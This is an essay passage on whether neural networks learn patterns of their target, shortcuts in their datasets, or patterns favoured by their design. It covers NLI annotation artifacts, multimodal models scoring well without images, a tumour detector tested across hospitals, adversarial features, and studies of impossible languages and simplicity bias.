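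A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical string if the sentence's words are rarer. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the grammatical sentence takes about six more bits to encode. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In a 2016 experiment that Ladyman and Nefdt describe, a network trained to choose between singular and plural verbs was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time with up to four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb.

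None of this shows that a model has captured the world. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) attributes chatbots' confident falsehoods to language models being imperfect because they "*only* model language". The compression argument has the same limit. If most writers repeat a false belief about bulls and the colour red, the best predictor of their text will repeat it too. It has to model what people say about bulls, but it has to model bulls themselves only where their behaviour affects what people write. Ladyman and Nefdt reserve judgement on whether language models capture modal structure beyond language.

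Even a good match with the world would leave open what a network's internal states are about. The coordinates of the 100 towns would fit 100 stars in a photograph equally well if the stars had the same spacing, so matching structure alone can't make the map a map of the towns. A causal link might, such as the one from the towns through surveyors and writers to the text. Ladyman and Nefdt discuss a 2020 argument by Bender and Koller that models trained only on text lack the right connection to the world, and mention others who think such models can refer to things indirectly. The no-miracles argument avoids the problem by claiming only quasi-representation, which a network could have without having any content about the world.

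### Where the patterns of grammar are

In a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article, Futrell and Mahowald argue that "grammatical subject" is a real pattern in Dennett's sense because it gives a compressed and useful description of how people and language models use words. The machinery underneath may be messy and correspond only loosely to the concept. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict human movements from atomic physics without the concepts of belief and desire. In Futrell and Mahowald's view, explaining subject-verb agreement without the concept of a subject would be similarly cumbersome.

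In their commentary *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns in language are patterns in what people say and write or patterns in cognition. They also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have the levels the wrong way round. One of Dennett's examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple, discrete rules, such as that a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. These rules are the bottom level, and complex moving shapes called gliders emerge from them. If language is like that, the formal rules of grammar may be the deeper reality, and the statistics of usage may be what emerges from them.

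In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so beliefs probably don't each correspond to a single thing in the head. Beliefs still help predict what people do, and Futrell and Mahowald think the objects of linguistic theory plausibly work the same way.

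This is a good defence of grammar, but like the bar code example, it doesn't settle whether a network that follows the pattern has a feature for it. Millière, a philosopher who comments on the same article, therefore wants a stricter standard. He argues that many stable statistical regularities would count as real patterns, whereas linguistic theories traditionally describe step-by-step procedures. He thinks researchers should find out which procedure a network carries out.

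### From the best predictor to a trained network

The compression argument is about the best predictor, or the one that uses the fewest resources. It applies to an actual network only if training produces something close to that ideal. Futrell and Mahowald show that networks can in principle implement rich grammatical systems, and say that whether a given network does so is an empirical matter. Murphy and colleagues, who criticize their view, compare language models to the circles of geocentric astronomy, which could approximate any path if enough were added. A method that flexible can predict data accurately without revealing what produced the data.

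An ideal predictor would identify the culprit in Sutskever's detective novel, but a real network could come very close to the lowest possible loss without ever solving a crime. Naming one of eight equally likely suspects takes three bits, while a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 220,000 bits at the rough figure of 2.2 bits per token for a large language model. Solving the crime would therefore reduce the total by little more than 0.001%. A defender of the argument can reply that the same skills, such as keeping track of who knows what, help predict many other sentences. That is plausible, but it means that the pressure to model something depends on how much text it affects, not on how important it is.

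A second gap is that ordinary training rewards a network for accurate predictions but does not penalize it for using more bits to store its parameters. The map of the towns beats the list because it is shorter, but a network with room for all 4,950 distances could learn the list and make no errors on the training text. Only a test on pairs of towns that never appear together in the text would show whether it had learned the map or the list.

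Experiments on English questions show that the rule a network learns may depend on its training objective as well as its data. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Will the dog bark?" But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the second gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Futrell and Mahowald report that McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same dataset with a different, more realistic objective, and those networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

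To find out what a particular network has learned, Millière recommends intervening on its internal activity. For example, a researcher can run the network on a sentence about a key and another about keys, then copy the part of the activity that supposedly encodes singular or plural from the first run into the second. If that part really encodes the subject's number, the predicted verb should change from "are" to "is" across many sentences. With a complicated enough scheme for translating network activity into the steps of a procedure, any network implements any procedure. Millière would therefore allow only fairly simple translations, and require the proposed procedure to predict what the network does under new interventions and on inputs unlike its training data.

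## The case that networks learn patterns of the dataset instead

Training lowers a network's loss by using whatever regularities the data contain, whatever their source. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a small mark in the corner of each picture. Anyone who has the pictures can use the mark to encode the list of diagnoses in fewer bits, perhaps saving as many as the shadows on the lungs would. The mark passes Dennett's test and is a real pattern in the pictures. But it comes from how the hospital took the pictures, and a network that relied on it would fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. Researchers call a dataset pattern a shortcut when a network uses it to succeed in training but the pattern stops working once conditions change.

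Much of the evidence for shortcuts comes from experiments in which researchers remove the part of the data that should matter and the network still does well.

### Giveaway words

In natural language inference, a program reads one sentence, the premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, a large dataset for this task. They showed photo captions to paid online crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind per caption. MultiNLI, a 2018 dataset, used the same method with more varied text.

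Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers relied on habits. To write something true, they often replaced a word in the caption with a more general one, such as "animal" for "dog" or "instrument" for "guitar". To write something that might be true, they added a cause or a purpose. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their worked example included animals outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick". Length was a clue too, as half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were ones that might be true.

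Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. Without the premise, it could not use the relation between the two sentences, but it still labeled 67% of SNLI correctly. Always giving the most common label would score 34%.

These habits help compress the labels. Three equally common labels take log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each. A sender using the classifier only has to say whether its guess is right and, if not, which of the other two labels applies. That takes *H*(0.33) + 0.33, or about 1.24, bits per label, which saves about 34,000 bits for every 100,000 labels. The habits count as a dataset pattern only because SNLI is meant to be about inference. A psychologist studying how people write under time pressure would regard them as the pattern to be learned.

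Gururangan and colleagues tested whether more powerful networks used these clues by dividing the test questions into easy ones, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such networks rely heavily on the clues. But the clues had led the classifier to the wrong label on the hard questions, so a network that used nothing else would have done very badly on them. The best network's score of 72.7% suggests that it had also learned something about how the two sentences relate.

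Cleaning the data of these clues is hard. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels, entailment and neutral. Some clues are also part of what the network is supposed to learn. For example, the word "animal" can signal entailment because "a dog is running" does entail "an animal is running".

### Answering questions about missing pictures

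The same check works on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 questions from six widely used tests without the accompanying images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images or videos, and they often described images they had not been given. This ratio overstates the effect because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random. The raw scores were still well above chance. On 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, where chance is about 20%, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them.

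Asadi and colleagues took a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, a language model that cannot process images, and trained it further on ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On questions it had not trained on, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model can't have learned to read X-rays, so its answers had to come from the wording of the questions and options and from how often each finding occurs in the collection, which depends partly on how common the finding is among patients and partly on how the collection was put together.

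In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, according to clinicians, nobody can answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them, where chance is 20%. Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options in each question with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's score fell to 20% without the pictures and rose to 90.9% with them. Its above-chance score without the pictures had therefore depended on the original set of options. The model may have memorized published questions, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together as options.

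*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit of eight publicly downloadable models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The auditors kept each question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray. One model answered yes whatever the picture. Four others used the picture, but when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, they kept about half of the answers that had been correct for the old one. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal models. On questions that required the picture, the best multimodal model beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points, measured as the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and accuracy on "no" cases. These models seem to combine shortcuts with patterns in the image, in proportions that their overall accuracy does not show.

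### One hospital's slides and another's

Taking away part of the input only works if the shortcut and the target are in separate parts, such as the question and the picture. When both are in the same picture, researchers can instead use pictures made under different conditions. Pizzochero and Ratti did this with their tumour detector, a standard 18-layer image network called ResNet18 that they trained to recognize breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They started with random parameters so that the network could learn only from their data. The data were patches of 96 by 96 pixels from microscope slides at Radboud University Medical Center (RUMC) in the Netherlands. Pathologists had marked the tumours on the slides, and half of the patches showed metastatic tissue.

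Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the training five times, each time holding out two of the ten slides for testing. On the held-out slides, the network reached an average AUC of 0.98, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen metastatic patch a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one 98% of the time. They then tested it on all 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital (CWZ), which prepares and stains its slides differently. The AUC there was 0.94, so the network put about 6% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 2%.

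They explain the result by dividing the patterns in each hospital's patches into two parts. One part is specific to the hospital and comes from its equipment and procedures. The other part is common to both hospitals and distinguishes metastatic tissue from healthy tissue. On this account, the network learned both parts at RUMC, and the shared part allowed it to work at CWZ too.

A hospital-specific pattern can help the network classify only if it differs between the healthy and metastatic classes. A stain that RUMC applies to every slide in the same way helps to compress the images but not the labels, because it looks the same on both kinds of tissue. A pattern that does help with the labels might be the way tumour cells look under RUMC's stain, or an accidental difference between the slides with many tumours and the slides with few.

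To measure how far each new patch was from the training data, Pizzochero and Ratti used the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They scaled this list to length one and called it *z*(*x*) for a patch *x*. The prediction score, which they also used for the proteins, is the average distance to the *k* nearest training patches *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, divided by the largest distance possible:

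*S* = (1/√2) × (1/*k*) Σ ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*ⱼ)‖.

A lower score means that a patch is closer to the training data. With *k* = 10, the median for the CWZ patches that the network classified correctly was 0.11, and none scored above 0.36. The median for its errors was 0.19, so the network tended to fail on patches farther from its training data. Among its correct answers, the network was also less confident on patches with higher scores, and the rank correlation between score and confidence was −0.85 at *k* = 100.

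Correctly classified patches from CWZ scored almost the same as those from the unused RUMC slides. At *k* = 1,000, for example, the medians were 0.19 and 0.18. Pizzochero and Ratti think this supports their view that most of a network's successes are accommodations, which matters for the no-miracles argument.

The small drop in AUC suggests that the network used a pattern present at both hospitals, but it is an assumption that this pattern is metastasis. Both sets of patches come from one public collection and were labelled by the same rule, so an accident of that process could be common to both. The prediction score can't rule this out, since a shortcut found at both hospitals would also place the CWZ patches close to the training patches. The training procedure may also explain some of the result. Pizzochero and Ratti randomly varied the brightness and colour of the training patches, which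 makes the exact shade of a stain a less reliable clue.

Even if the shared pattern comes from tumours, it may not be the one a pathologist would name. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of a part of a network that responds to aeroplanes. That part might be detecting either aeroplanes or shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and we could not tell which by testing it only on photographs of aeroplanes. Pizzochero and Ratti accept that their network need not use the patterns that pathologists rely on.

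### Patterns that people cannot perceive

Changes too slight for a person to notice can fool image networks. In one example, a faint, carefully chosen change made a network classify a photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many such adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label. Researchers had first thought that they exploited noise that a network had memorized.

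"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses "feature" for any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With the label *y* written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is clearly positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst small change to every image. A non-robust feature can still be very useful. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values is raised by 0.05 standard deviations of the noise in one class and lowered by the same amount in the other. A single value reveals little about the class, but if the noise in each value is independent, their sum gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. Yet an adversary can reverse the pattern by shifting each value by only 0.1 standard deviations.

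To find out whether photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then gave the image that class as its label. To a person, the new training set would look mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for instance. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

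| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. All images of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned what people see in them would get nearly every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come from patterns that people don't notice. Different networks can learn these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool another network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the other network's adversarial examples.

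These patterns are real by Dennett's criterion, whether or not anyone can perceive them. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the experiment shows only that the patterns hold throughout a collection. They could come from the dogs and cats themselves or from how people took, selected and stored the pictures.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, cautions that a pattern can be more than noise without being a property of the thing in the picture. Some patterns that people can't perceive may be properties of the thing, like the colours in plumage that many birds can see but that looks plain to us. Others may be artefacts, which predict something about the scene without being in it. A lens flare shows where the light is coming from and how strong it is, but nothing in the scene has its shape. Buckner used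 to get a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering in the field of vision, whenever he cycled through a certain forest on a sunny day, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly without being part of it.

The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example of an artefact. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden step overshoots just beside it. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the step, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot accurately shows where the step is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Buckner thinks similar interactions between data and processing could occur inside a network. Such an artefact would come from the network's own operations, so it would not be a pattern in the dataset.

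Whether something is an artefact also depends on what one wants to know. A film director, for example, may add lens flares on purpose. McAllister's argument that every pattern has a cause leads to the same conclusion. McAllister's example is the height of the sea, which is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of differences in gravity, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of factors such as tides and currents. Someone studying currents has to subtract the gravity pattern, but someone studying the Earth's crust would want to keep it.

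Later work limits what we can infer about data from adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had already noted that Preetum Nakkiran could construct adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and were useless for training new ones. Being easy to fool therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a hidden pattern.

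### Testing for invariance

One way to separate patterns of the target from patterns of the dataset is to collect data on the same target in different ways and see which patterns persist. Suppose that at the hospital with the portable X-ray machine, the mark in the corner agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time and the shadows on the lungs agree 85% of the time. A network that could use only one of them would do better with the mark. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, the mark agrees with the diagnosis no more often than chance. The shadows still agree 85% of the time, so they are invariant across the two hospitals.

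Pizzochero and Ratti regard this kind of test as the best way to confirm that a network has captured its target. They mention that some researchers go further and treat whatever is invariant as a cause, but they take no position on this. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) applies the same idea to language. It points out that a test set with the same giveaway words as the training set makes a model seem better than it is, and it uses tests on other datasets as a check.

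In practice, patterns rarely persist unchanged or vanish entirely. McAllister argues that any pattern found in one dataset is also present in the next, with more or less noise, and that no particular amount of extra noise separates real patterns from bogus ones. For example, the network's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.94, but we can't tell from those figures how large a fall would have counted against it. Invariance is therefore hard to use as a definition of what is real. It can still serve as evidence, because a clue that loses nearly all its value at a second hospital is unlikely to be a property of tumours.

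The test's main weakness is that it can't detect an artefact that every dataset shares. If both hospitals kept their portable machines for the sickest patients, the mark would agree with the diagnosis 90% of the time at each and would pass. Something similar happened with MultiNLI, which has one set of test questions based on the same kinds of text as the training data and another based on different kinds. The premise-blind classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35% on either. Crowd workers had written all the hypotheses to the same instructions, so their habits carried over to the new kinds of text. The problem is bigger for large language models. People seldom write down what everybody knows, whether in novels, news reports or encyclopaedias, so testing a model on another kind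 of text would not expose a mistake caused by that omission.

The test can also reject a real pattern. If a disease looks different in two groups of patients, a pattern that belongs to the disease in one group may not appear in the other.

Interventions help when new datasets would contain the same artefacts as the old ones. Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's shows whether a model uses the picture, but it replaces both the lungs and the mark in the corner, so it can't show which of them the model uses. In the chest X-ray audit, researchers therefore also covered up the area that a radiologist had marked and, for comparison, an area of equal size elsewhere. This method requires someone who knows where to look, and nobody does in protein folding, where networks may depend on complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule. Buckner suggests intervening on the proteins themselves.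 If chemists could use such a pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, he would count that as strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact.

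## The case that what a network finds compressible depends on its design

A photograph of an elephant shows both the animal's outline and the wrinkles in its skin. Both are patterns of the target, and either would help a network name the animal, so the data alone don't determine which one it uses. The choice also depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. On the third view of what networks learn, this bias strongly influences which patterns a network picks up. The formal argument for the view starts from Kolmogorov complexity, because the length of a string's shortest description depends on the machine that decodes the description.

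### When two machines disagree about simplicity

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit on this dependence, now called the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where *K*ᵤ and *K*ᵥ are the Kolmogorov complexities of *x* on the two machines. The constant is the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. It hardly matters for a string of a billion digits, but for a short string it can matter more than anything in the string.

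In two hypothetical programming languages, Copy and Flip, a program consists of a five-bit number followed by a starting block, and the number sets how many times the block is doubled. Copy doubles a block by appending a copy of it, and Flip by appending the block with every 0 and 1 exchanged. In Copy, doubling 01 three times gives 0101010101010101. In Flip, doubling 0 four times gives 0110100110010110. Neither language's operation can shorten the other's string, so a programmer would have to write out all sixteen digits. Both languages can also run any program, and defining the other language's operation takes 100 bits.

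| String | Bits in Copy | Bits in Flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0101…, 16 digits | 7 | 21 |
| 0110…, 16 digits | 21 | 6 |
| 0101…, 1,048,576 digits | 7 | 107 |
| 0110…, 1,048,576 digits | 106 | 6 |

At sixteen digits, each language reveals a pattern in one string but not the other, because the other needs a 21-bit program, which is longer than the string. At a million digits, both languages compress both strings greatly, but which string is simpler still depends on the language, and would at any length. The theorem therefore gives good assurance that long data judged to contain some pattern in one language will be judged so in another, but much less that the patterns will be ranked the same way.

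A network's architecture (the layout of its layers), tokenizer and optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters) together correspond to the machine in the theorem. The length of a prequential code, for instance, depends on the untrained network and the training program. But a network of fixed size is not a universal machine, so the theorem doesn't limit how much the code lengths of two designs can differ. One design might learn a pattern later than another and then predict just as well, which adds a fixed number of bits to its code. If it never learns the pattern, its code needs extra bits for every item.

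### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence of such a difference comes from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

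A network with the same small filters can learn to go by shape, so the filters alone don't explain the preference for texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label, it went by shape 81% of the time. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that changing the architecture had only a small effect, and that how engineers prepared the training images mattered much more. Many engineers crop each photograph at random for variety, and a tight crop often cuts off the outline.

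More recent vision models rely more on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% shape answers for a very large transformer. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reported that rewording the prompt was enough to move the figure from 49% to 72% for models that take both images and text. The preference for texture was real, but it came more from how networks were trained than from convolution.

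### Text in reverse

Reading direction provides a cleaner test, because in theory it shouldn't matter. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens already read, and this product is the same in either direction. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) illustrate this in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* with the 81 equations from 1 × 1 = 01 to 9 × 9 = 81. Read forwards, each factor takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits, and the answer takes none because the factors determine it. Read backwards, 3 × 4 = 12 takes 2.75 bits for the 2, 1.58 for the 1, 2 for the 4 and none for the 3. The total is 6.34 bits in both directions.

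Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained pairs of identical networks on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. At 405 million parameters, the backward network's loss was higher than the forward network's by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French, or about 0.03 and 0.11 bits per token. At 4.9 million parameters, the French gap was only 0.15%, and the backward network did slightly better in English. The gap also grew as the networks read longer stretches of text.

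Papadopoulos and colleagues regard the asymmetry between forward and backward prediction as intrinsic to the data, since they found it in eight languages and in two older recurrent designs as well as in transformers. But the entropy of the data is the same in both directions, so the difference must lie in how hard the predictions are to compute, just as factoring the product of two primes is harder than multiplying them. On a dataset of such products, an ideal predictor would need about 25 bits per example in either direction, but a forward network needed 32 and a backward one 44. The arrow of time in text therefore seems to depend on both the data and the kind of learner, and the designs they tested are all the same kind of learner in this respect.

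Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, with the text in forward, backward or one fixed scrambled order. Forward models did slightly better than backward ones, but models of scrambled text did far worse at every size, although a fixed scramble loses no information. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism with which a transformer weighs earlier tokens. In the models of forward and backward text, attention gave more weight to the nearest and most distant tokens. The pattern was different in the models of scrambled text, so the bias comes from the training data as well as the architecture.

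### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have claimed that language models learn real languages and languages no human could learn with equal ease. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models on each version from scratch, five times per version. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In others, they applied the same shuffle to all sentences of a given length, shuffled words only within small windows, reversed the text, or moved a marker for the verb's number and tense four places to the right.

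The models predicted unaltered English best. Random shuffles were the hardest to predict, followed by fixed shuffles and then shuffles within windows, which were easier when the window was smaller. Reversal and displaced markers made much less difference. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models are biased towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together.

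*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger models. It reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. The table converts its figures into extra bits per token compared with English in its normal order.

| Change to English | GPT-2, small | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
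| Fixed shuffle for each length | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Reversal from a random point on | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Verb marker four words late | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The random shuffle adds real unpredictability, so it makes text harder to compress for a network of any design. The fixed shuffle can be undone by a short program. By Kolmogorov's measure, the shuffled text is more complex than English by the length of that program, perhaps a few thousand bits. At 0.66 extra bits per token, GPT-2 would need 66 million extra bits to encode 100 million tokens. The shuffled text still contains all the patterns of English, but GPT-2 can't make full use of them.

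The tokenizer matters too. When the verb marker came four tokens late instead of four words late, GPT-2's penalty fell from 0.41 to 0.11 bits. The network receives its text as tokens, so it can count them more easily than words, though words are presumably the more natural unit for people.

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages. But their large models had already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of earlier training. Within the Qwen family, the gap in perplexity for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then fell to 17% at 14 billion.

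Tests on other languages gave conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language was easier than all its altered versions throughout training, and in Italian one mild shuffle did about as well. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons in nine languages and found the real language easier in only 28, about what chance would give. They used a different tokenizer and training schedule, and concede that such choices could have changed the results, but argue that a genuine bias shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

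Ziv and colleagues' results look less contradictory when sorted by type of change. Networks did better on the real language in eight of nine cases when neighbouring words were swapped. They did so in only two of nine when whole sentences were reversed, which leaves every word as far from its neighbours as before, and in two of nine when only the first and third tokens were exchanged. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from a bias towards locality. However, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports more than twice the loss for reversed text as for normal text. It used a single training run per condition, and the contrast with the other studies suggests that its set-up explains the result.

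Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary, because there is no measure of how much more impossible one is than another. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoid this problem by measuring locality exactly. They call a language *k*-antilocal if the *k* symbols before any position carry no information about the symbol there. To build one, they interleaved *k* + 1 independent sequences, so that neighbouring symbols from the same sequence ended up *k* + 1 places apart. For comparison, they joined the same sequences end to end, which leaves the entropy unchanged.

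GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on every language, for every *k* from 1 to 8. But it took longer to learn the interleaved versions, and the delay grew with *k*. This delay adds to the code length only once, like the constant in the invariance theorem. DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in gaps using the text on both sides, learned both versions equally easily. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from predicting tokens one after another, though the two networks also differ in other ways, such as how they encode position. Their languages each have only six symbols and one dependency length, so the result doesn't explain why GPT-2's loss stays higher on shuffled English.

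Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the impossible languages networks struggle with are more complex or random, and that networks lack human priors because they learn the others easily. The first point holds for random shuffles but not for fixed ones. Futrell and Mahowald, co-authors of Kallini's study, reply to the second that a bias can suit language without ruling anything out. They add that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. Whether the bias is human matters to linguists, but even a bias unlike ours would affect which patterns a network finds.

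### A shared preference for simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that different designs share a preference for simple rules, and that this matters more than their differences. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s show that, averaged over every possible way of labelling data, no learner does better than guessing on new examples. Almost all of those labellings are incompressible, since at most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets are far more compressible, so a general preference for simple rules can help with many of them, even though the theorems seem to imply that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner.

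As a test, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each entry into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to convolutional networks. The tables have no spatial layout, but the networks still generalized. A mathematical guarantee covers most of their performance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate on *n* training examples by at most

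√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *K* is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the trained network's rule. If *K* is 10,000 and *n* is 100,000, the limit is about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence, and with a million examples it is about 6. The choice of machine enters here as well. On one that needed 5,000 more bits for the same rule, the 19 points would become 23.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is exponentially more likely to produce number sequences that have short formulas, and that GPT models with random parameters are too. A single unit shows how a network could be biased toward simple rules before any training. The unit outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise, where the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 0 or 1. If one draws *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* evenly between −1 and 1, the unit gives "always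 1" in 27% of draws and "always 0" in another 27%. Picking at random from the 16 possible rules for two such inputs would give either of these only 12.5% of the time. The unit never gives the rule "1 if the inputs differ".

Larger untrained networks often show the same preference for simple functions, but not all do. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found that the preference depends on components such as ReLUs and on how layers pass on and rescale their values. With other components, they could build networks biased towards any level of complexity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of deep networks to structured data combined with a preference for simple functions that is just strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. The shared bias is therefore a result of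 design, and engineers have presumably kept the components that work.

A bias toward simple rules doesn't suit every problem. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search for better activation functions than the ReLU. For images, the search found functions almost identical to those in common use. For tabular data and some other tasks on which networks have often struggled, it found functions that bias networks toward more complex rules and perform better.

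Goldblum and colleagues give strong evidence for the broad claim that different network designs treat structured data as simpler than noise. But they measured the simplicity of number sequences in small languages of their own, and convolutional networks can generalize on tables without finding the same rules as other designs. The same broad agreement holds between Copy and Flip, since both million-digit strings are highly compressible under either one.

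### Selecting patterns and inventing them

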